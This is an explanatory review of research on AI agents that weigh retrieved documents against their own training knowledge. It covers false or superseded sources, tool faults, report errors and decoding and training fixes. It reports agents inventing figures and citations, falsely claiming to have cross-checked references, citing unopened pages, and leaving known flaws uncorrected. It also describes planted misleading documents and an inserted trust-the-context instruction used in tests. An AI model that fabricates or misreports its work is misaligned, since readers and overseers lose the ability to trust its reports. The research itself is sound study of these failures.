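All five models could say which source had the better record, but Qwen3.5-27B almost never used that information in its answer, which depended far more on the order of the text. Results also varied by scenario. GPT-6 Sol seemed to ignore whether evidence was independent in this design, but in another it moved by 42.3 points. Independence matters on the web because ten discount sites may all give the shop's limit as 30 days after copying the same old page.

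The three models in Zhu and colleagues' research systems also recognised bad sources but did not always act on that knowledge. When asked to check the planted documents with a search tool, all three classified every document as misleading, but they then adopted many of the false conclusions while writing reports.

The instructions may partly explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source and added a rule for weighing them, the effect of swapping records rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 65.0 in Qwen3.6-27B. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point.

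### When the tools deliver the wrong thing

An agent can also go wrong when every document is genuine, if a tool delivers the wrong one or only part of the right one. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested this with 80 invented company policies, each in a current and a superseded version, and asked three questions about each policy, for a total of 240 tasks. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did every task with no fault and with eight different faults. They did each run both with and without a program that repairs the format of tool output.

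| Fault | What it could look like in the shop | Success without format repair | Success with format repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The current policy arrives intact | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Changed schema | The policy tool renames the field "days" and the assistant's software rejects the result | 0% | 91.3% |
| Conflicting evidence | Both policies arrive | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Corrupted metadata | The current policy has the wrong status or department label | 90.0% | 89.7% |
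| Partial output | The tool times out before it has returned everything | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Missing output | The tool returns nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Stale index | The search uses a copy of the files made before the limit changed | 0% | 0% |
| Permission denied | The assistant may not open the policy | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong session | The tool returns the policy for wholesale customers to someone who bought one pair | 0% | 0% |

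The repair program worked well when the schema (the agreed format of a tool's output) had changed, because the right information was still there. It made no real difference to the other faults.

Many of the zeros follow from the scoring rule. A run succeeds only if

$$S=E\wedge R\wedge G\wedge V$$

where $E$ means that the answer is correct, $R$ that the search found the required documents, $G$ that the answer cites only retrieved documents, and $V$ that every tool's output has a valid format. If the current policy is missing from the index, no model can succeed, and a model that rightly says it can't find the policy also scores zero. The table therefore measures what format repair can fix, not how sensibly the models behaved.

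When the model received documents from the wrong session, it cited them but still failed the task in about 78% of runs. In one example the correct limit was 45 days, but the model answered 30 because the text came from another session. A program that checks answers against their citations would have approved that answer. With a stale index, the model cited the documents it received but failed the task in only 24 of 4,320 runs. In Shams's stale-index example, the model returned no usable answer.

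Shams argues that developers should repair such faults outside the model. A model can't refresh an index or find out that a tool has confused two customers, and it shouldn't try to get around a denied permission. Ordinary software can compare the customer number on a document with the one in the conversation, check when the index was last updated, and retry a failed tool. In a small test with one model and eight tasks, controls like these raised safe outcomes from 36 to 72 out of 72. The number of correct answers hardly changed (25 without the controls and 24 with them), so the improvement came from not answering when the evidence was unsafe. Shams designed both the faults and the controls, and a live system probably wouldn't do as well.

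Software outside the model can also rely too heavily on its inputs. The search in LayerRAG-Bench used each document's status and year to favour current policies. Without that step, the required document ranked first in 48.3% of tasks, down from 89.6%. Filtering by department instead put the right document first in 95.4% of tasks, but in none when the department labels were corrupted. The models still succeeded about 90% of the time even with corrupted metadata, probably because the search gave them three documents and they could read the text. That figure may be too high because the metadata in these runs also contained the answer in a separate field.

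### Why one level of trust can't serve both cases

A false web page and an unusual local rule can look much the same to a model, since both contradict what it learned in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reading anything the model considers a 30-day limit nine times as likely as a 14-day one. It then reads a page that says 14. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(14\mid\text{page})}{\Pr(30\mid\text{page})}=\lambda\cdot\frac19,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{page says 14}\mid\text{limit is 14})}{\Pr(\text{page says 14}\mid\text{limit is 30})}$$

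Here $\lambda$ measures how much the model trusts the page. The model should accept 14 only if $\lambda$ is above 9. If it uses the same $\lambda$ for every page, any value above 9 makes it accept both the shop's real policy and every equally surprising false claim, and any value below 9 makes it reject them all. Raising $\lambda$ for all pages reduces memory override but increases over-compliance, and lowering it does the opposite.

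The model can get both cases right if it uses different values of $\lambda$ for different sources. If the shop's current policy page has a $\lambda$ of 99, the odds become 11 to 1 in favour of 14 days. If an unknown discount site has a $\lambda$ of 3, the odds are 3 to 1 against 14 days.

Those values are hard to choose because habits that protect an agent on the web can fail in a company's files. In Shah and Ozgur's worlds, several sites support each true claim and usually only one supports the false claim, so comparing sources works well. But the shop's 14-day limit may appear on a single page, while thousands of other pages about returns give 30 days. An agent that required a second source would reject the correct rule. Similarly, preferring records to summaries would have protected GPT-5.4 from the false supplier report. But the shop's records may show refunds after 20 days because a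 manager made exceptions, and a new customer needs the policy, which is the summary in this case.

A document's appearance is no safer as a guide to whether it is true. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced agents' search results with generated documents and separately varied whether they looked trustworthy, were relevant and were true. When every document was true but looked unreliable, GPT-5-mini on its highest reasoning setting reached its search limit without answering in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0% when the documents looked trustworthy. Search-R1, a small open agent, ignored the warning signs and was right about 80% of the time in both conditions, but ignoring them would have been a weakness if the documents had been false. The assistant should follow the owner's hurried chat message about gifts, even though it looks less official than a well-designed scam.

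A model's own knowledge can protect it from false documents, but only on subjects it knows. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini on its medium setting still answered 60% of HotpotQA's Wikipedia-based questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are obscure, accuracy fell almost to zero for all twelve systems that Rousseau and colleagues tested.

The system can supply some of the missing information from outside the text. It has a record of whether a page came from the shop's policy folder or the open web, and it can pass this to the model however reliability is estimated. The right level of trust also depends on the question. The shop sets its own return limit, so its policy page needs no second source on that question. But if the page states that customers can never return faulty shoes, consumer law may contradict it, and the assistant should give more weight to an official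 page about the law.

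## How do these errors reach finished research reports?

Suppose the shop's manager asks a research agent for a long report on whether to change the returns policy. The report has to give the shop's own limit, competitors' limits, the cost of returned shoes and a recommendation. The manager will probably read the summary and check a few citations.

A full check takes much longer. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, split 20 research runs into single claims and planned steps, and counted about 286 claims and 155 steps per run. Their annotators spent 10 to 20 seconds on each, or roughly one to two and a half hours per run. If each claim has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance that all $n$ claims are right is

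$$\Pr[\text{no errors}]=(1-e)^n$$

If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a run with 286 claims would be free of errors 5.6% of the time. Real errors cluster because later claims depend on earlier ones, so more runs would be free of errors than this suggests, and the faulty runs would contain more errors.

### Three senses of "supported"

A claim can be true, it can have a citation that supports it, and it can rest on the best evidence available to the agent. A report on the shop could mix these in several ways:

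| Sentence in the report | True? | Does its citation support it? | Does the best available evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Customers have 14 days", citing the current policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Customers have 14 days", citing the gift card page | Yes | No | Yes, but the report doesn't cite it |
| "Customers have 30 days", citing the old policy when the agent also had the new one | No | Yes | No |
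| "Customers have 30 days", citing the only policy in an outdated index | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Many shops allow 30 days", with no source | Yes | No | No, if the agent found nothing on the subject |

An automatic citation check covers only the third column. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that such a check could miss. Google's research agent was estimating the market for the carbon strips that metro trains use to draw current, and it assumed six replacements a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. The agent had also found a 2023 paper on strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, which it cited elsewhere in the report but didn't use to estimate the replacement rate.

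### Company facts that never reach the report

A report can also fail by leaving out relevant facts from a company's files. *DRBench* (Abaskohi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks for invented companies, with 1,093 sub-questions whose answers a good report should include. The agent has to combine private emails, chats, slides and spreadsheets with information from the public web. The files also contain distractors, which are plausible facts about the company that are irrelevant to the question.

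| Agent | Required facts reported | Distractors avoided | Claims supported by their citations | Report quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRBench's own agent with GPT-4o | 13.2% | 95.8% | 58.0% | 88.2 |
| The same agent with GPT-5 | 36.5% | 93.2% | 72.1% | 93.4 |
| The same agent with GPT-5, given the files directly | 38.9% | 95.5% | 75.8% | 92.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, given the files directly | 42.0% | 96.9% | 83.6% | 93.0 |

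A language model that graded report quality on six criteria, including completeness, gave an average of 88 out of 100 to reports that omitted about 87% of the required facts. A manager who doesn't already know the missing facts could easily make the same mistake.

An agent that reported nothing from the company's files would avoid every distractor, so the high distractor scores are weak evidence of an agent's ability. The distractors were also irrelevant rather than false, so the scores provide little evidence about over-compliance with wrong documents.

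Abaskohi and colleagues report that their agent often relied on prior knowledge or web pages instead of the company's files. Memory override could explain this, but they didn't record the models' closed-book answers, so they can't confirm it. Sometimes the agent reported a fact but left out part of it. For the grocery chain Lee's Market, Llama 3.1 405B correctly reported that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts, but it omitted the figure's date and got no credit.

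The agents were no better at recognising when the files lacked information they needed. One task asked how Lee's Market could use FSMA 204, a US food-traceability rule that did not appear in the files. Agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of the rule itself, and none found the relevant text.

### Footnotes, placeholders and other traps

Finding the right file doesn't help if the agent takes the wrong number from it. In May 2026, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three agents on 70 consulting tasks whose source files contained deliberate traps. Three of their examples show errors in different directions:

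| Task | Trap | Expected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a call centre with the best in its industry | The slides give the best centres' average call time as 5.5 minutes, but a policy footnote corrects it to 6.2 | Using the headline figure and reporting a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6 |
| Decide whether a car-parts maker should enter the EU | A note in a spreadsheet allows exports only | Assuming a local factory or joint venture, which turns "no" into "yes" |
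| Choose between a fixed freight contract and market rates | The policy file contains a $400 fuel price but requires the current market price | Using the $400 placeholder and choosing market rates |

In the footnote and fuel-price mistakes, the model follows a figure that doesn't apply. In the export mistake, it ignores a correct local rule, perhaps because factories and joint ventures are common ways to enter a market.

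Asthana and colleagues give the rate of missed traps for each agent, but not for each kind of trap. These are the shares of the 70 tasks on which they recorded each failure:

| Agent | Missed a trap | Invented data | Didn't read the files | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 14% | 24% | 4% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 19% | 23% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 34% | 69% | 39% | 10% |

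The rates are rough. A language model assigned the labels from experts' written comments, and its labels overlapped only weakly with those from a keyword check. If an expert lowered a score without mentioning the trap, the miss would not appear in the table. Claude may also have missed some traps because it never read the files whose footnotes contained them, rather than because it misjudged the evidence.

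At least two of the worked solutions are unreliable. In the freight task, shipping at market rates costs $4.95 million plus 8,100 times the price of a ton of fuel, while the fixed contract costs $9.9 million. The fixed contract is cheaper only when fuel costs more than about $611 a ton. The solution uses a price of $620 and chooses the fixed contract, but it also gives a price range of about $600 to $650. An agent that correctly looked up a price of $600 would choose market rates and contradict the solution. Another solution multiplies 103 rupees by 1.5 million units and gets 154.5 crore, ten times the correct 15.45 crore (a crore is ten million).

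Even allowing for such mistakes, few reports were ready to use. Only 13% to 16% of each agent's reports met the combined standard for expert scores and automatic checks. On 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent's report met it.

### Plausible values and citations

When an agent has no figure for a section of its report, it can leave a gap or write something that fits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied this with FINDER, a set of 100 report-writing tasks with 419 checklist items. From about 1,000 reports, they developed DEFT, a classification of 14 kinds of failure. Of the failures they found, 38.8% were in writing, 33.1% in retrieval and 28.1% in reasoning about the task, according to their detailed breakdown. The figures in their introduction differ slightly, at over 39% for writing and over 32% for retrieval.

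Fabrication was the most common kind of failure, at 19.0%. In one report, Kimi K2 wrote that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year between 2003 and 2023. Private investors seldom publish such detailed results, so the figure was probably invented. Another report included the claim that the agent had cross-checked every reference, although several links didn't work.

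The second most common kind, at 16.3%, was failing to gather enough outside information. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define this as relying too heavily on internal knowledge or earlier assumptions, so their definition includes a cause. Their example, a review of recent genetics research that mostly cited papers from 2015 or earlier, doesn't establish that cause, because the agent might have remembered those papers or its search might have returned them.

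An automatic judge can also misclassify a true claim as fabricated. In a sample analysis by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled two events dated July 2025 as false "future events", though the study appeared that December. It also described Bases, a built-in plugin that the note-taking program Obsidian introduced in 2025, as nonexistent. Such mistakes may be uncommon, since human experts largely agreed with the automatic classification of two other agents' reports, but they would inflate the fabrication figures most for recent events.

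Zhan and colleagues checked the whole search record as well as the final report. They gave six agents 100 questions, chosen largely because they had caused many errors in two other agents. Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. They call these claims fabrications, but a true fact from the model's weights could also count as one unless the judge accepted it as common knowledge. Another 7.5% to 21.4% of claims cited the wrong source even though the agent had retrieved a document that supported them, like the 14-day claim that cites the gift card page.

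Some wrong citations link to real pages, so checking that a link works won't expose them. One task about delivery riders in India limited which sources Claude could use. Claude cited the datasheet of an electronic component and two programming-forum pages about reading data files. Perhaps it had looked for help opening the client's files and then listed those pages as evidence.

Refusing to answer more often doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhan and colleagues altered 25 questions so that they had no answer. Gemini's agent didn't recognise any of them as unanswerable, even with two attempts at each. An open agent from Salesforce recognised 80%, but answered none of 25 ordinary questions correctly.

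### Early mistakes and late evidence

An early error does more harm when later steps depend on it. If the shop's agent wrongly notes "30 days" at the start, it may look up the trade average, conclude that the shop is typical and recommend no change. The report could still cite a good source for the trade average.

Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on an earlier unsupported claim. That is fewer than three steps in a run of 155, though one could be enough to misdirect a report. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that appeared to lead to others came in the first third of the run. An automated comparison identified many of these links, but a claim can follow logically from an earlier one without having been derived from it.

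Agents also used less of what they found later, even though later results tended to be more relevant. A 14-day policy found late may therefore have little effect on the report, especially if the agent's own guess guided its searches.

Repetition may matter too. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and compared groups of high relevance. Agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, which the researchers interpret as a preference for repeated information. That would put the shop's single policy page at a disadvantage. But they counted a group as used if the agent used any passage in it. If every passage has the same chance $u$ of being used, a group of $s$ passages counts as used with probability

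$$1-(1-u)^s$$

If $u$ is 10%, the figure is 10% for a single passage and 27% for a group of three. Agents would therefore seem to favour large groups even if they had no preference for repetition.

### Failures that only the working files reveal

Some agents run experiments as well as searches, so the evidence against a report may be in files the agent created. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs in August 2026, in which eight systems each attempted 100 tasks based on published science. They gave a judging agent the code, logs and data as well as the reports, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. These are six of them:

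| Failure | Share of runs | Where a checker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw but didn't correct it | 82.5% | The agent's own review |
| The conclusion didn't follow from the method | 77.5% | The report and the experimental output |
| The code differed from the method described | 72.1% | The code |
| A claim couldn't be traced to any run | 60.5% | The logs |
| The agent found relevant knowledge but didn't apply it | 33.9% | The search record and the experimental design |
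| A citation didn't support its sentence | 19.0% | The cited source |

In one run, the agent's report cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for the company's sustainability ratings. The agent had never opened that address, according to the log, and its attempts to open similar ones had failed. Fei and colleagues could not tell whether the numbers came from search results or from the model's memory. Someone reading only the report would have seen precise figures and a link to the company's own site.

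A correct conclusion can also hide a failure. Another agent found the paper its task was based on, described the paper's method as easy to replicate, and then used a different measure. The agent still got full marks because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the published one.

The judging agent found 80.7% of the failures that human experts had marked in 50 runs, compared with 63.5% for a single model call that saw only the transcript. The agent also had more detailed instructions, so its access to the files may not explain the whole difference. Fei and colleagues don't report the agent's accuracy for each pattern, so figures such as the 82.5% are uncertain.

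More capable models may reduce some of these failures more than others. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max, but claims that went beyond the agent's evidence were about equally common in all eight systems.

### Which errors came from prior knowledge?

None of these five studies compared the agents' wrong claims with the models' closed-book answers, so none shows directly that a model's prior knowledge overrode a document. Some of the errors have a simpler explanation. The 5.5 minutes and the $400 were in the client's files, so an agent could have copied them without knowing anything about call centres or fuel. An agent that describes a flaw and then leaves it uncorrected contradicts its own findings, regardless of what it learned in training.

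Other errors are consistent with a conflict but don't prove one. They include the company facts missing from DRBench reports and a market-entry plan that doesn't reflect the export-only note. The Volkswagen ratings and the 30.2% return may also have come from the model's weights, but there is no sign that the agent had read a document with different figures. If it hadn't, the model was filling in missing figures, which is a grounding failure but not memory override.

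An engineer could separate these causes by extending the earlier tests of the shop's assistant to each wrong value in a report:

1. Look in the log to see whether the agent had the correct document in its context. If it didn't, the error is not memory override.
2. Search everything the agent retrieved for the wrong value. If a page contains it, alter the value there and see whether the report's figure follows.
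3. Compare the wrong value with several closed-book answers from the same model. For a private fact, ask for its best guess about a company of that kind.
4. If they match, run the task again with only the correct document.

A match is stronger evidence when other causes would seldom produce the same value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model says "30 days" in 14 of 20 closed-book attempts, and that someone who misread the policy would arrive at 30 only one time in ten. The wrong answer is then seven times as likely under memory override as under misreading:

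$$\frac{\Pr(30\mid\text{memory override})}{\Pr(30\mid\text{misreading})}=\frac{0.7}{0.1}=7$$

The same closed-book test would help explain the figure for Duan Yongping's fund. If Kimi K2 keeps giving 30.2% without any documents, the number is probably stored in its weights, whether or not it is true. If it gives a different return each time, it probably made the figure up while writing the report.

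## Can a model be trained or steered to rely on the right source?

If a model answers "30 days" despite having the current policy in its context, a developer can change how the system turns the model's probabilities into words, or train the model to answer differently. It is hard to reduce memory override without increasing over-compliance.

### Amplifying the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed an early method called context-aware decoding. The system computes the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the document in the context and once without it. It then favours the tokens that the document made more likely. For an answer $y$,

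$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{p(y\mid\text{with document})^{1+a}}{p(y\mid\text{without document})^{a}}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's assistant gives "14" a probability of 0.45 and "30" a probability of 0.55 when it has the current policy. Without the policy, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. With $a=1$,

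$$\text{score}(14)=\frac{0.45^2}{0.05}=4.05\qquad\qquad \text{score}(30)=\frac{0.55^2}{0.95}\approx 0.32$$

Dividing each score by their sum raises "14" to about 93%, which corrects the memory override.

The same arithmetic would promote a false document. If the shop's limit were really 30 days and the 14 came from an unreliable website, the probabilities could be identical, and "14" would again rise to 93%. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the policy multiplied the odds of "14" by $\lambda\approx 15.5$. Context-aware decoding with $a=1$ multiplies them by $\lambda^2$, and it squares $\lambda$ for every page, reliable or not. A weak source with a $\lambda$ of 5 would ordinarily leave "14" at 21%, but squaring $\lambda$ raises it to 57%, making it the more likely answer.

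Shi and colleagues tested the method on the passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped names, and counted the swapped name as the correct answer. LLaMA-30B gave that answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with $a=1$, so the method makes a model more likely to follow documents, including false ones. On unaltered passages, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, but that of the larger of two FLAN-T5 models fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. The FLAN-T5 model already read such passages well because its training had included the same question set.

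### Adjusting only the uncertain words

A developer may want to push a model towards its documents in one setting and towards its own knowledge in another. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, built CK-PLUG, which allows both and leaves most words alone. It first measures the model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, and then computes the "confidence gain" from the document:

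$$CG=H(\text{without document})-H(\text{with document})$$

If the gain is negative, the document has made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict. In the shop example, the policy raises the entropy from 0.29 to 0.99 bits, so the method acts. It then scores the leading candidates using a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In terms of the same two probabilities, the score works out as

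$$\text{score}(y)=p(y\mid\text{with document})^{\,1-\alpha}\;p(y\mid\text{without document})^{\,2\alpha-1}$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the closed-book probability, and "14" falls to 5%. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ratio of the two probabilities, and "14" rises to 94%. At $\alpha=0.5$, the candidates rank in the same order as when the model has the document.

Bi and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on documents with falsified answers. For LLaMA3-8B, the memorisation ratio was 43.5% with ordinary decoding, 9.9% at $\alpha=0$ and 71.9% at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0$, adjusting every token instead of only those with a possible conflict reduced the share of this model's outputs that contained either the true or the false answer from 82.4% to 53.8%.

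The confidence gain can't detect every conflict, though. If a false page raises the probability of "14" to 99%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, so the gain is positive and CK-PLUG doesn't change the answer. This may be one reason LLaMA3-8B still gave the false answer in 22.5% of cases at $\alpha=1$.

The wide range also shows only that the control works, because someone still has to choose $\alpha$. Bi and colleagues offer an automatic setting:

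$$\alpha=\frac{H(\text{with document})}{H(\text{without document})+H(\text{with document})}$$

But CK-PLUG normally acts only when the document has raised the entropy, and in those cases this formula always gives a value above 0.5. The automatic mode can therefore push a model towards its own knowledge but never towards the document. In the shop example, $\alpha$ is 0.78, and the probability of the correct "14" falls from 45% to about 16%. Bi and colleagues tested the automatic mode on ordinary retrieval tasks with four models and six question sets. Scores rose in 20 of the 24 combinations, mostly by less than two points.

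TCR, which Ye and colleagues built after their study of embeddings, gives the model three signals to help it choose between sources. Two trained encoders estimate whether a passage is about the question and whether it is factually consistent. The third signal, "self-answerability", estimates whether the model could answer from its own knowledge. A small network turns the three numbers into vectors and places them before the prompt, and the system learns to use them during training. With Llama-3-8B, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms) of 84.3, compared with 79.1 for the best competing method.

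The evidence on whether TCR reduces over-compliance is unusable because the reported results conflict. Ye and colleagues report a 29.3-percentage-point drop with TCR in cases where a misleading document overrode the model. But in their detailed results for Llama-3-8B on one question set, the corresponding measure, labeled "lower is better", rises from 19.5% to 61.9%. The label may be reversed, since they mark the highest values as best, but the 42.4-point rise would still not match the reported 29.3 points.

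### Writing out the conflict

Methods that change token probabilities need access that companies using a commercial model often lack. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a method that needs only a prompt, which they call Context-Driven Decomposition. The model writes out five steps:

1. Give the answer that the document supports.
2. Give the answer from its own knowledge.
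3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the statement responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

Chen and colleagues paired 2,250 questions from public question sets with their original passages and with versions that a language model had altered to mislead. On the altered passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy rose from 63.0% with an ordinary RAG prompt to 78.1% with the five steps. Most of that improvement was possible with a single instruction to override the context when it conflicted with established facts, which reached 73.5%. The gain from the five steps was large for swapped names (58.4% to 88.0%) but small for changed dates (68.8% to 71.3%, within the margin of error). A superseded policy is more like a passage with the wrong date, so the five steps may help less there.

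With the original passages, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. Whether the method is worth using therefore depends on how many documents are false. If it gains $G$ points on false documents and loses $L$ points on true ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of false documents exceeds

$$\frac{L}{L+G}=\frac{17.7}{17.7+15.1}\approx 54\%$$

Few company archives could be that bad. Chen and colleagues also tried running the five steps only when a separate check found a strong contradiction, which it did for 30% of the altered passages. Accuracy on those passages was 68.5%, one point higher than expected from choosing 30% at random.

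The written steps may not show how the model reached its answer, either. When Chen and colleagues inserted a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The statement barely affected the accuracy of three Claude models, which had also improved with the five steps, by 2.2 to 4.6 points. The researchers present the method as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend it for general use.

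### Training with misleading documents

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can fail when a document conflicts with what the model already knows. If a false document leads the model to write "14" every time, the correct answer "30" never appears, so training cannot reinforce it.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, addressed this with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. The model answers each question both with and without the document. Training then takes the answers written without the document and adjusts their probability as though the model had written them with it. An answer's reward $R$ is 1 if it matches the benchmark's answer and 0 if it does not, and its "advantage" compares that reward with the others in the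 pool:

$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For answers from the model's own knowledge, Lin and colleagues multiply negative advantages by a factor $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, so that the model keeps using that knowledge. Suppose four answers written with the shop's policy in the context give the correct 14 days, and four written without it give 30, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On one of the question sets, $\beta$ fell to 0.01 within eight training steps. That would shrink the −1 to −0.01, so training would hardly discourage "30" while still reinforcing "14".

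Lin and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and altered passages from ConFiQA and compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data.

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the CK-PLUG paper) introduces TRACE, a method that creates training examples from debates. The model to be trained answers a question, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third model decides when to stop. Each example has a label showing whether the document, the model's own knowledge or both supported the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones from the debate. The debates are used only for training, so they don't slow down the finished system.

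SPARK, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns how much each feed-forward layer should contribute. ParamMute turned down a fixed set of these layers, whereas SPARK sets a multiplier for every layer at every token:

$$g^{\,l}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-(w_l^{\top}h+b_l)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state entering the layer, and $w_l$ and $b_l$ are the only numbers that training changes. The multiplier starts at 1 and can range from 0 to 2, so it can weaken or strengthen a layer. To build the training data, Li and colleagues asked the model each question five times without documents and kept the questions on which at least three answers agreed. If the majority answer was right, they added an unhelpful passage and rewarded the model for keeping its answer. If it was wrong, they added a correct passage and rewarded the model for changing its answer.

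The table lists the comparison's score first, then the method's. The ConFiQA rows give the share of exact matches on multi-step questions. The SPARK row gives the average F1 score, which credits partial matches, across six question sets. It includes only questions where the document and the model's own answer disagreed.

| Method and model | Compared with | Wrong or unhelpful document | Correct document |
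|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.9 → 43.9 | 77.6 → 75.1 |
| Knowledgeable-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.6 → 55.4 | 78.1 → 73.8 |
| TRACE, Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledgeable-R1 | 43.9 → 47.6 | 75.1 → 90.9 |
| TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledgeable-R1 | 55.4 → 50.2 | 73.8 → 91.4 |
| SPARK, Qwen3-8B | Ordinary RAG prompt | 40.5 → 52.0 | 66.1 → 66.1 |

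These are much better trade-offs than the five-step prompt offers. By the same break-even formula, Knowledgeable-R1 would be worth using over ordinary reinforcement learning if more than about 13% of documents were false with Qwen, or 24% with Llama. Lin and colleagues report no degradation with correct documents, which is true compared with an untrained model but not always compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their headline gain of 22.89 points covers only questions that the model could already answer without documents.

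Some of the improvement has little to do with choosing between sources. After training with Knowledgeable-R1, Qwen correctly answered 36.7% of the questions in the wrong-document set without any document, up from 25.9% before training. With a wrong document, it answered 43.9% correctly. The wrong documents can still help because, as Huang and colleagues explain, these questions require several steps and only one step in each document is wrong.

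TRACE leads partly because it finishes its answers. Models trained on conflicts sometimes stopped in the middle of a name, writing "Fort Dear" for "Fort Dearborn", which exact matching counts as an error. TRACE therefore penalises early stopping. Removing that penalty and a related one lowered its average score from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates lowered it to 62.8%. The scores for other methods match those published by Lin and colleagues to two decimal places, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Differences in training and decoding may therefore account for some of TRACE's lead.

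Formatting had a similar effect on SPARK's results with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding only the format of the answers raised the average score across three question sets from 59.9 to 65.2, and also rewarding correct answers raised it to 69.1.

The share of wrong documents in training also matters. When only 1% of the training passages were wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered 17.3% of the questions with wrong documents, compared with 14.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When half were wrong, it reached 43.9%. Lin and colleagues take the small gain at 1% as evidence that the model learns when a document is unreliable, rather than just how often documents are wrong. The much larger gain at 50% suggests that the frequency matters too. Li and colleagues trained their own, lighter version of Knowledgeable-R1, which raised Qwen3-8B's average score with unhelpful documents only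 slightly, from 40.5 to 41.3.

### The benchmark decides which source is right

None of these methods determines which source deserves trust. The training methods teach a model to trust whichever source the benchmark counts as correct, and that differs between benchmarks. When a model repeated a falsified document, Shi and colleagues counted it as a success and Lin and colleagues counted it as a failure. Lin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use ConFiQA's altered passages to test whether a model resists false information, while Li and colleagues describe ConFiQA as a test of whether a model follows the document it receives. Because the passages are the same, a model can do well on both tests only if something else indicates which behaviour is correct.

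The questions are also mostly about public facts, such as who holds an office or where an athlete played. A model that knows many of these facts can do well by relying on that knowledge, but it would not know a shop's private rules. The models trained with Knowledgeable-R1, TRACE and SPARK had at most 14 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for the much larger models that many companies use.

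Li and colleagues' choice of unhelpful passages creates another problem for company use. They looked for passages that were similar to the question but did not contain the model's answer, and many of these don't contradict the model at all. One question asks which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about a different footballer, Peter Ford. The model is rewarded for answering "Manchester United" from memory. But the shop's assistant should abstain when a search finds only pages about gift cards. SPARK rewards answers and not abstention, and Huang and colleagues dropped every question for which neither the document nor the model gave the correct answer.

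### False facts and valid local rules

Training a model to reject "the capital of France is Rome" might also make it reject a company rule such as "returns within 14 days". None of the experiments above tested this with real company rules, but several of their results are relevant.

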